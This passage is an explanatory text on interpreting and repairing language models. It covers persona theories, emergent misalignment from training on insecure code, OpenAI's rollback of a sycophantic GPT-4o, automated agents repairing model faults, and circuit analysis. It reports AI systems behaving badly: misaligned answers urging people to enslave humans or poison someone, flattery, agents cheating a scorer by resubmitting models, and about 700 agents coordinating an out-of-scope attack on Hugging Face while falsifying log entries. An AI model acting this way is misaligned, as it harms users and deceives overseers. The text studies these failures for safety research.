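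This approach explains a language model's text, or its actions if it can send emails or run programs, by describing a character with beliefs and goals and what in the prompt or training made that character likely. It leaves out how the network computes what the character would say.

### A test with twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues think "role play" is a useful description but can mislead, because an actor usually learns one part in advance, while a language model keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation goes on.

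They illustrate this with a guessing game. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then puts yes-or-no questions to it. A human player would choose an object at the start, but the chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. (A chatbot that can write hidden notes could avoid this by recording an object first.)

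Regenerating a model's reply several times can also help to show why it made a false statement. Suppose a model names France, the 2018 winner, as world champion because its training data ends before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. It will probably say France every time, because it is playing an honest character with outdated information. If a model is making something up, its answers will vary widely.

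A model playing a dishonest character may also repeat itself, but its story should change with what the listener knows. A model playing a crooked car dealer, for example, would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A tester who plays both buyers can catch these lies without examining the model's weights.

### Dennett's stances and real patterns

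The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its physical state and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as having beliefs and desires and work out what it would be rational for it to do. People who play against a chess computer usually take the intentional stance, because looking for its best move is far easier than following its circuits.

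In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett asked whether the beliefs we attribute in this way are real or only convenient fictions. He answered that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every element. He used the Game of Life as an example. If a grid of 100 by 100 cells holds only ten gliders, listing the cells takes 10,000 bits, one for each. A glider needs about 18 bits, with 14 for its position, two for its direction and two for which of its four shapes it is in. So 180 bits describe the whole grid, and until two gliders meet, we can predict it by moving each one a cell diagonally every four steps.

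Dennett allowed such descriptions to have exceptions, as long as the effort they save outweighs their errors. He also imagined a Life pattern large enough to work as a chess computer. Someone could predict its behavior by applying Life's rule to an enormous number of cells, or predict many of its moves with far less effort by treating it as a player who wants to win.

For a language model, the physical stance would mean predicting its output from the physical state of its hardware. From the design stance, we expect it to continue a text in the way its training favoured. From the intentional stance, we ask what the character it is playing believes and wants. By Dennett's standard, the character is real to the extent that a short description of it lets us predict many replies, even if it isn't a separate part of the network.

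### Persona vectors

Shanahan and colleagues took no position on whether a network represents its characters internally. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for finding such representations. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, the method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. Researchers record the network's internal activity in two contrasting groups of replies, one with the trait and one without it, and average each group. The persona vector is the difference:

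*v* = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

If one of the numbers in this activity averages 0.8 in evil replies and 0.3 in the others, *v* has 0.5 in that position. Researchers steer the model by adding α*v* to its activity while it writes. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. They can also monitor the model by measuring how far its activity has moved in the direction of *v*.

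*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) summarises the results on vectors for evil, for flattering the user and for making things up. Each vector caused the matching behaviour, and the same vectors were involved whether a trait came from the prompt or from further training. The evil vector could also be broken down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which were active on pre-training text about those topics.

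Lu and colleagues found a direction in the network's activity with the AI assistant at one end, close to helpful human professionals. Pushing models toward the other end seemed to make them stop identifying as AI assistants. The same direction already existed in versions of the models that had only been pre-trained.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, combine these findings into a general account. In pre-training, a network learns to simulate many characters. Post-training, the later stage in which developers turn the network into a chatbot, refines one of these characters, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. To predict the effect of training on a prompt and a reply, we ask what sort of character would answer the prompt that way, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. For instance, a model trained to use archaic names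 for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct for part of the 19th century, when a person who used those names might have lived.

We can treat each training example as evidence about which character is speaking. Suppose a helpful assistant would put an unrequested security flaw into 1% of its programs, a malicious assistant would put one into 50%, and the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against the assistant being malicious. One flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 50, which makes them 20 to 1 against. A second makes them 2.5 to 1 in favour, and a third 125 to 1 in favour. But if the user asked for a flawed program, both kinds of assistant would write one, so the flaw isn't evidence for either kind.

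### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by a reply that contained an undisclosed security flaw. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the team wanted to know whether the model could describe its own behaviour. It rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, as they might have expected, but it rated its alignment with human values at only 40.

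They then gave it ordinary questions unrelated to code. One of its answers was that AI should enslave humans. Another was a suggestion that a woman tired of her husband bake him muffins containing antifreeze. Answers like these made up 20% of its responses to a small selection of questions and 5.9% of its responses to a larger set. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* and Quanta Magazine describe several comparisons:

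| Further training | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| None | Almost never |
| Insecure code, with no explanation | 20% on selected questions |
| Secure code for the same requests | None found |
| Insecure code that the user asks for, for educational purposes | None found |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the request | Only when the trigger is present |
| Lists of numbers with evil associations, such as 666 | Yes |

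The team also compared the code-trained model with "jailbroken" models, which had been trained not to refuse dangerous requests. The code-trained model refused such requests much more often, but gave more malicious answers to innocent questions. So training on the code had done something other than weaken the model's refusals.

Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. The simulator view had been published more than two years earlier, but it had not led many of them to expect these results.

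This account explains the educational control well. The replies are the same in both cases, but they suggest a malicious author only when the flaws weren't requested. It explains the amount of training needed less well. In the calculation above, three examples were almost conclusive, but The Decoder reports that models trained on 500 different examples showed little misalignment. Even after 6,000, most answers were harmless. Marks and colleagues themselves think the evidence doesn't support treating training as strictly equivalent to updating on evidence.

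### OpenAI's search for the character

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect isn't specific to code, since training on bad advice in any of eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, also produced it. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

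They then used a sparse autoencoder to divide the network's activity into 2.1 million features. They compared the activity of these features on 44 questions before and after the bad training and selected 1,000 whose activity had increased. They added each one to the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that most strongly controlled harmful answers.

The strongest feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was mainly active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training text. It was also active on prompts that ask a model to play a character in order to get around its rules. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o produced replies in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their harmful answers. Its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study.

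The researchers chose the ten features for their effect on misalignment, so what else activates them is more telling evidence than the effect itself. The search did not favour features for villains over features for security flaws or factual mistakes. Most of the other nine respond to sarcasm or fiction, including one that responds to sarcastic bad advice.

The features also helped to predict behaviour. A feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice than in those trained on subtly wrong advice, and the models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but harmful answers appeared in tests only at higher proportions.

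Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, it was common, and it had appeared after a short period of training.

### Replications and a rival explanation

Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect many times. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 26.8% of the time after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after risky financial advice and 27.3% after dangerous sports advice. Each figure comes from 1,344 replies.

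There is less agreement about why training on bad examples of a narrow task makes a model misaligned on other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) contrasts two accounts. On the inference account, which is close to the persona selection model, the network treats the bad examples as evidence about their author and revises a representation that it uses for every subject. On the accumulation account, training changes whatever weights help with the narrow task, and the misalignment is a side effect because some of those weights also affect unrelated answers.

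To test the first account, Nadaf looked for a representation of the author in an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any bad training. Nadaf ran the same reply through the network twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Because the reply's words were identical, differences in the network's activity on them had to come from the description of the speaker. These differences largely overlapped across four unrelated subjects.

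Blocking this part of the network's activity during training on bad advice reduced harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part with the same number of dimensions left them at 27.5%. Adding it to the original model, which had not been trained on bad advice, produced harmful answers up to 45.4% of the time.

These results support the inference account, but the blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice itself. Nadaf's measure of that learning fell from 0.90 to zero. We wouldn't expect a model to generalise from a narrow lesson it never learned, so the blocking experiment can't show why the lesson normally generalises.

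A second result fits the persona explanation less well. When Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure and educational code on this model, the versions trained on insecure code gave harmful answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on educational code 4.5% to 8.0%. The difference that Betley and colleagues had found was missing and, if anything, reversed. A small difference in the expected direction appeared in the first step of training but not in the answers. These results come from one author and one model, and the rates of misalignment were low, so they don't overturn the original finding. But the educational control is some of the best evidence for the persona explanation, and its result may not hold for every model.

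In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activity on a question before the bad training could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that the pattern of harmful answers depends partly on what the model had already learned, though not necessarily on characters.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows why such explanations need care. The researchers reproduced the misalignment, then trained the model on good financial advice. It seemed to recover almost at once and to resist a second round of bad advice. This apparent resistance was an artefact of the data. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. It would have been easy to misread the first result as a character who had learned a lesson.

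Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that researchers have supported each explanation with different models, data and training methods, so nobody has been able to compare the explanations directly. They built a common test of eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and applied it to eight models and 13 training sets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways, so if there is a misaligned character, it isn't always the same one. They trained each combination of model and training set only once, but the result agrees with that of Wang and colleagues, whose code-trained models talked more about control while their advice-trained models gave more harmful recommendations.

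### Does the view rule anything out?

Fiction contains almost every kind of person, so a critic can object that any behaviour will fit some character. If training on insecure code had made GPT-4o unusually cautious, someone could have explained that it was playing a programmer who had learned from his mistakes.

Marks and colleagues explain away some cases that don't seem to fit the theory. Chatbots have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, which few educated people would say. Their explanation compares the network to an author who wrongly believes that water boils at 50°C, and so writes characters who believe it too. One Claude model worked out that 3 + 5 = 8, replied that this was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a consistent character and failing. Both explanations are plausible, but if every mistake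 a human wouldn't make is put down to the network portraying a character badly, very little could count against the theory.

The best reply is that some of the view's predictions could turn out to be false. It predicts that the same code will have different effects depending on whether the user asked for it, which was true in the original experiment but not in Nadaf's. It also predicts that stories about AI will affect how chatbots behave. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

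Dennett's standard, which judges a description by how much work it saves in prediction, also applies to characters. If describing the model as a single villain predicts its answers about money, marriage and politics, the description saves a lot of work. It saves much less if researchers need a new mixture of ten features for every set of training data, and nothing if they choose the character only after seeing the answers. On current evidence, the persona view predicts the general direction of misalignment fairly well but not its amount or exact form.

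### Is a chatbot still a simulator after more training?

Shanahan and colleagues limited their argument to models that had only been pre-trained. They warned that the distinction between the simulator and its characters might start to break down with further training. Developers now do far more post-training than they did in 2023, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good results, can produce goal-directed behaviour without human examples. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level this way.

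Marks and colleagues describe a test that shows some change after pre-training in how a model continues a user's words. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide whether the task is a simple probability problem about dice or a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stops just before the result, and the model continues it as the user. It wrote "heads", which meant the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it consistently favoured the task that the Assistant prefers. The version with only pre-training usually gave the two results about equal chances.

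A pure simulator of text should have no preference about how a user's coin lands. Marks and colleagues consider several explanations for why a model might seem to have one. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have affected other voices the network simulates. They are unsure how much of chatbots' behavior the persona selection model explains. In its defense, they argue that training can produce a good assistant more easily by reusing existing characters than by building a new source of goals. Their impression is also that their account didn't become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

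They also give an example in which understanding the characters might not be enough. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob honestly doesn't know, and Alice never answers the question. The system deceives its users although neither character lies, and someone who examined only the characters' motives would miss the deception.

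### Reading human motives into text

The last objection is that talk of characters encourages people to treat a program as a person. Shanahan and colleagues proposed the idea of role play to prevent this. They argue that the system is only playing a part, and that nobody with a will to survive is behind the words. Marks and colleagues have a similar theory but draw nearly the opposite practical lesson. They recommend reasoning about the Assistant as if it were human, and even treating it as though it had moral status, because the network might otherwise portray it as resentful.

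The two positions are compatible if we keep the character separate from the network. A reader can say that Hamlet wants revenge without thinking that the printed page wants anything. The distinction also helps explain some odd claims, such as when a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. This makes sense as a line for a human shopkeeper, and looking for a motive behind it would be a mistake.

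People find it hard to distinguish a language model from the character it simulates, especially when a chatbot speaks in the first person and remembers what they told it. Role play can also cause real harm. Shanahan and colleagues note that a user tricked into sending real money to a real bank account won't be comforted to learn that the program was only playing a swindler.

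## Repairing a trained network that behaves unexpectedly

Davis could repair MYCIN with one new rule because the trace showed him where a rule was missing. A trained network has no such place, so engineers have to change it indirectly and then find out what else they have changed. If a chatbot starts to flatter its users, for example, the tendency may depend on millions of weights that also affect everything else it writes.

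### From a complaint to a repair

Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, correctly gives Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it may contradict that answer if the user offers a $200 tip for an answer they like. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) includes two proposals for repairing this fault, one by a human researcher and one by an AI agent, which together illustrate how such a repair proceeds.

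The engineer first has to reproduce the fault. One bad reply proves little, because the next may differ. Under the human proposal, the engineer asks each factual question in two or three neutral wordings, samples about five answers, and keeps the question only if nearly all the answers are right. This excludes questions the model gets wrong out of ignorance. The engineer then asks the remaining questions again under pressure and notes where the model gives in.

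The next step is to find the fault's limits. The proposal covers three kinds of pressure, in which the user pushes the model to deny a fact, builds a request on a false premise, or asks it to write a false statement. It also includes cases where the user pushes the model towards the truth, because a model that has merely learned to contradict users would fail those.

The cause may lie in the data, the reward or the network's internal features. If a model abandons right answers under pressure, its training text may have contained many speakers who give in, or the people rating its answers may have preferred agreement. The network may also still represent the right answer, but something stops it from reaching the output. The human proposal cites a 2025 experiment by Irpan and colleagues that supports this last idea. When they copied Gemma's internal activity on a neutral prompt into its run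 on a pressured one, its resistance to pressure rose from 49% to 86%. More than one of these hypotheses can be true, since a bad reward could have led the network to develop the internal mechanism.

Both proposals then train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agent anticipated that this might teach the model to ignore *any* text added to a question, including a legitimate request for a short answer. It therefore built pairs of examples that differ only in whether the added statement is true, so that the model has to correct "Sydney" as the capital of Australia but accept "Canberra".

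Finally, the engineer tests for side effects, starting with the ones the repair seems most likely to cause. Here the worry about instructions was justified. The method that Chen and colleagues report for deception lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. If that is too much, the engineer can keep only part of the change:

new weights = old weights + λ × (repaired weights − old weights)

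With λ = 0.5, every weight moves half as far. The engineer then has to repeat all the tests, because the benefit and the damage may not shrink at the same rate.

### Choosing a repair

Changing the instructions is the fastest option. Developers usually give a chatbot a system prompt, a text that precedes the user's messages. They can rewrite or restore it in minutes. In a study that the human proposal cites, an instruction to be honest made models about 9 to 12 percentage points more honest under pressure. This gain is modest, and the weights behind the fault don't change, so the fault may return when a user pushes harder.

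Further training changes the weights, so the repair doesn't depend on a reminder in every conversation. But all ten models that Chen and colleagues repaired, each for a different fault, became worse at following instructions. No single decline was large enough to rule out chance, but a decline in all ten suggests that the effect is real. One of the models also lost 10 points on school mathematics. Training can also make the fault worse. The human proposal cites a case in which training on a small set of preferred and rejected answers reduced a model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, when the aim was to increase it.

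Refusal is the side effect to watch for most closely, because a model that refuses more requests looks safer on almost any safety test. When agents tried to repair ten faults at once in GLM-4-32B, a larger model, their highest-scoring version got 48.0 on the researchers' combined safety measure, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed the refusal check.

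Steering with a persona vector or a similar direction is easy to adjust or switch off, and it also tests a hypothesis about the cause. The risk is that the same direction has other functions, as when Nadaf's block on misalignment also stopped the network from learning its task. The agents working on flattery often steered a copy of the model away from flattery and trained the model to imitate that copy, which was not needed after training.

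A direct edit to the weights can make a change like this permanent with little computation. The agents' defense against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules) combined further training with edits to a direction that controls refusal. An engineer who saves the old values can undo an edit exactly. Even a small edit can be unsafe, however, and, like Astra's, it may raise a test score without repairing the ability the test is meant to measure.

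When engineers suspect a particular batch of training data, they can go back to the version of the network from before that batch and train again without it. If the fault disappears, they have also learned something about its cause. Retraining takes little compute when the batch is a few thousand examples, such as the insecure code that produced emergent misalignment. Removing pre-training text means repeating the stage that takes the most compute, and engineers cannot delete a document from finished weights as they could delete a rule from a program.

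Returning to an earlier version of the network suits an emergency because engineers don't have to diagnose the fault first. They already know how the earlier version behaves, but they lose every improvement made since, and the method is useless if that version already had the fault.

### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI used two of these repairs within a few days in April 2025, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported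 that free users had the old version back by Tuesday and that paying users would get it later that day.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

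An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. Training favours whichever reply has the higher weighted total:

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
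| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

If two changes each move 0.1 of the weight from the main signal to the ratings, the honest reply still scores higher after either change alone. After both, the flattering reply scores higher and training starts to push the model toward flattery, a problem engineers would have missed if they had tested the changes one at a time.

Before release, the combined model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. The user trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal OpenAI now suspects caused the problem. A model that had learned to please raters would probably do well in that trial.

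Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers than to these impressions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision, added tests for flattery to its release process, and said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when trials with users looked good.

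Willison (2025), who writes about language models, compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage, except that the fault was in a chatbot's personality. The account is similarly open, but its diagnosis is less certain than in a typical outage. OpenAI describes its findings as an early assessment and says that the changes "may have played a part". Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so its success doesn't show which ones were responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have to train versions with different combinations of the changes, which means eight versions even for just the three it names.

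### Agents that search for repairs

OpenAI missed the flattery before release because it had no test for it. Chen and colleagues studied what AI agents can do when tests already exist. They chose ten faults, including flattery, deception, social bias and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, they chose a small model, with 2 to 7 billion weights, that clearly had it.

Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper explaining it. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions, and they couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

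The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on each test:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

One hallucination test started at 0.577, so a repair that raised it to 0.80 would close 0.223 of the available 0.423, or 53%. The researchers combined the three to five tests for each fault by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any test fails to improve, so the agents couldn't neglect the hardest one. A method that closed 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three tests would score zero, although its arithmetic mean would be 50%.

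The agents improved all ten models. Their top methods also worked on a test for each fault that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further checks worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations with another AI that tried to provoke the fault, the repaired models did better in almost every comparison. For seven of the faults, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the best agent method closed 85% of the gap and the best human idea closed 20%.

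That comparison favors the agents, because they could learn from each result, while the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts at each fault, some of which will have been lucky. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score. None of the methods the researchers report involved cheating.

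A more realistic trial used Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours and over 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on the researchers' measure of alignment. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

These are good results for repair, but they are much weaker evidence about causes. An agent had to write down why it expected a method to work before seeing the score, so it couldn't invent a reason afterwards. But the score doesn't test that reason, because a method can succeed for a different one, and the agents kept whatever scored well.

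Chen and colleagues also limited what the agents could use against flattery, to see which part of a method mattered:

| Methods allowed | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Imitating example answers, from public data only | 6.0% |
| Imitating example answers, from any data the agents could make | 4.5% |
| The same, plus matching the probabilities of a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

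The training method mattered far more than the choice of data for removing the flattery, at least in these single runs on one model. The table shows what removes the flattery but not what caused it, which could have been bad data rather than the original training method.

Repairs that carry over to new situations are better evidence that the agents found something general. When a team working on hidden instructions had only one test to guide it, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but 2.0% on a second test and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. The agents had repaired the model's behaviour on only one kind of question. With several tests, the repairs did carry over, though it is still unclear what had changed in the networks.

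Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's diagnosis of the fault and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that agents can find repairs without a better theory of the fault, as long as someone has built good tests.

That condition is the main limitation. The study covers faults that people already know how to measure, and the researchers didn't check whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in a model that is still misaligned. Good test results can mislead even without automated researchers, as the GPT-4o release shows. Researchers can test diagnosis separately from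 repair by planting the faults themselves, so that they know the right answer. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with planted hidden behaviours.

### Explaining what 1,200 agents did

Diagnosing a fault is harder still when it involves many systems. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to explain why. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

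The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. To see how complete the records were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the records covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out better forgeries.

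METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their tasks. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the required way, and within hours the agents had found a way to calculate the final answers without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got their answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. The agents' pursuit of a high score therefore explains the attack only if we include their mistaken belief about the scorer.

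The investigators had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When asked for each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check these classifications carefully, and the two motives are hard to separate because an agent might look at other agents' records to learn about the scorer.

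An individual motive also doesn't explain why so many agents joined at once. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the message board to over 90% in a single day, after one of them reported an important first success. Some agents acted as coordinators, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to the same coordinator. Others gave up their own chance of completing a task to get information for the group. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had sometimes trained to collaborate, which might account for this behavior, but the investigators did not examine their training.

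The messages are strong evidence of what the agents did together and in what order. The agents' interest in the scorer is also fairly well supported, because it appears in their reasoning, their messages and the work they assigned one another. The 60% and 30% figures are much less well supported. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading for the investigators, and copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that, as a reader, the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

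Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part for that reason. This counts against the idea that they misunderstood what they were allowed to do, but it doesn't explain why recognising the limit so rarely stopped them. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine which training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures deal with the cause.

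This investigation couldn't answer those questions because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so nobody could reproduce the behaviour and change one thing at a time. An obvious experiment would be to tell the agents truthfully that the scorer looks only at the final answer. If METR is right about the motive, most of them should then submit their answers and leave Hugging Face alone. OpenAI can remove the impossible tasks and block the agents' means of communication without running that experiment, but METR's evidence doesn't show whether agents with the same training would then behave better in a different test.

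## Judging whether an explanation is adequate

We can't judge whether an explanation is adequate until we know what someone wants it for. METR's account of the attack on Hugging Face may satisfy someone who wants to know what the agents did, but be of little use to someone deciding whether similar agents are safe to run.

An explanation meant for prediction has to give correct answers about cases that nobody used in building it. "The ant repeats its movements every 104 steps" passes this test on the highway, although it doesn't explain the highway itself. An explanation meant for control has to identify something we can change and correctly describe the effect of changing it. Trust is harder to justify, because the explanation has to cover cases nobody has tried, including the worst ones. Someone who wants to understand a system has to be able to work out what would have happened if things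 had been different, which Beisbart's super-scientist Susan could not do.

The purpose also determines how exact an explanation has to be. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) quotes Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. Nora Belrose adds that they have to choose a measure of precision.

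### Causes and mechanisms

Most of the tests that researchers use draw on two philosophical accounts of explanation. In James Woodward's interventionist account, X causes Y if changing X would change Y while everything else that affects Y stays the same. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down won't produce one, so the barometer reading doesn't explain the storm. On this view, an explanation is good to the extent that it shows which changes would alter the outcome.

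Carl Craver's mechanist account requires more of an explanation, which must identify the parts that produce the behaviour, what each part does and how they are organised. A part belongs to the mechanism if changing it changes the behaviour and setting off the behaviour changes what the part does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate the difference between a law and a mechanism with a metal rod that gets longer when heated. "All metals expand when heated" is a true law and is enough for someone who wants to control the rod's length. The mechanism is that the atoms vibrate more vigorously and move further apart.

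The accounts are compatible, because researchers usually find mechanisms by intervening.

### A circuit that picks the right name

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, can complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed that the model does this by finding all the names, discarding any that appear twice and outputting the one left.

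They measured performance by the logit difference, the natural logarithm of the right name's probability divided by the wrong name's. The average over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name was more likely than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but its average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task. The figures probably differ because the 99.3% compares only two names, while the model can also continue with some other word. Belrose's point about choosing a measure therefore matters even for a task this simple.

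GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, the units that move information from one word's position to another. Wang and colleagues assigned 26 of them to seven groups. Three groups correspond to the steps of the proposed method:

- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
- S-inhibition heads use this to direct the next group away from "John".
- Name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

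Two smaller groups detect the repetition in a different way. The negative name movers make the right answer less likely, perhaps because this limits the penalty in training when the model is wrong. Backup name movers normally do nothing useful for the task, but take over if somebody disables the ordinary name movers.

To check that the name movers copy names, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended to a given name. For all three heads, the name was among the five most likely outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

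The circuit is now a poor test of automated tools because it is so well known that an AI agent that appears to discover it may only be recalling published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit by referring to published work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues, who worked at Redwood Research.

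### Scoring a circuit

To find out what a circuit can do by itself, researchers disable everything outside it and run the network. Wang and colleagues disabled each head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average output over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. They didn't set the outputs to zero because later parts of the network may rely on a head's usual output.

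The simplest measure is circuit error, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define as

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and network agree) / (all inputs tested)

A circuit that gives the network's answer on 97 of 100 inputs has an error of 0.03.

Wang and colleagues used three criteria instead. Let *M* be the whole network, *C* the circuit, *F* the average logit difference, and *C*∖*K* the circuit after disabling a set of parts *K*.

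- **Faithfulness:** |*F*(*C*) − *F*(*M*)| is small. The circuit does the task about as well as the network.
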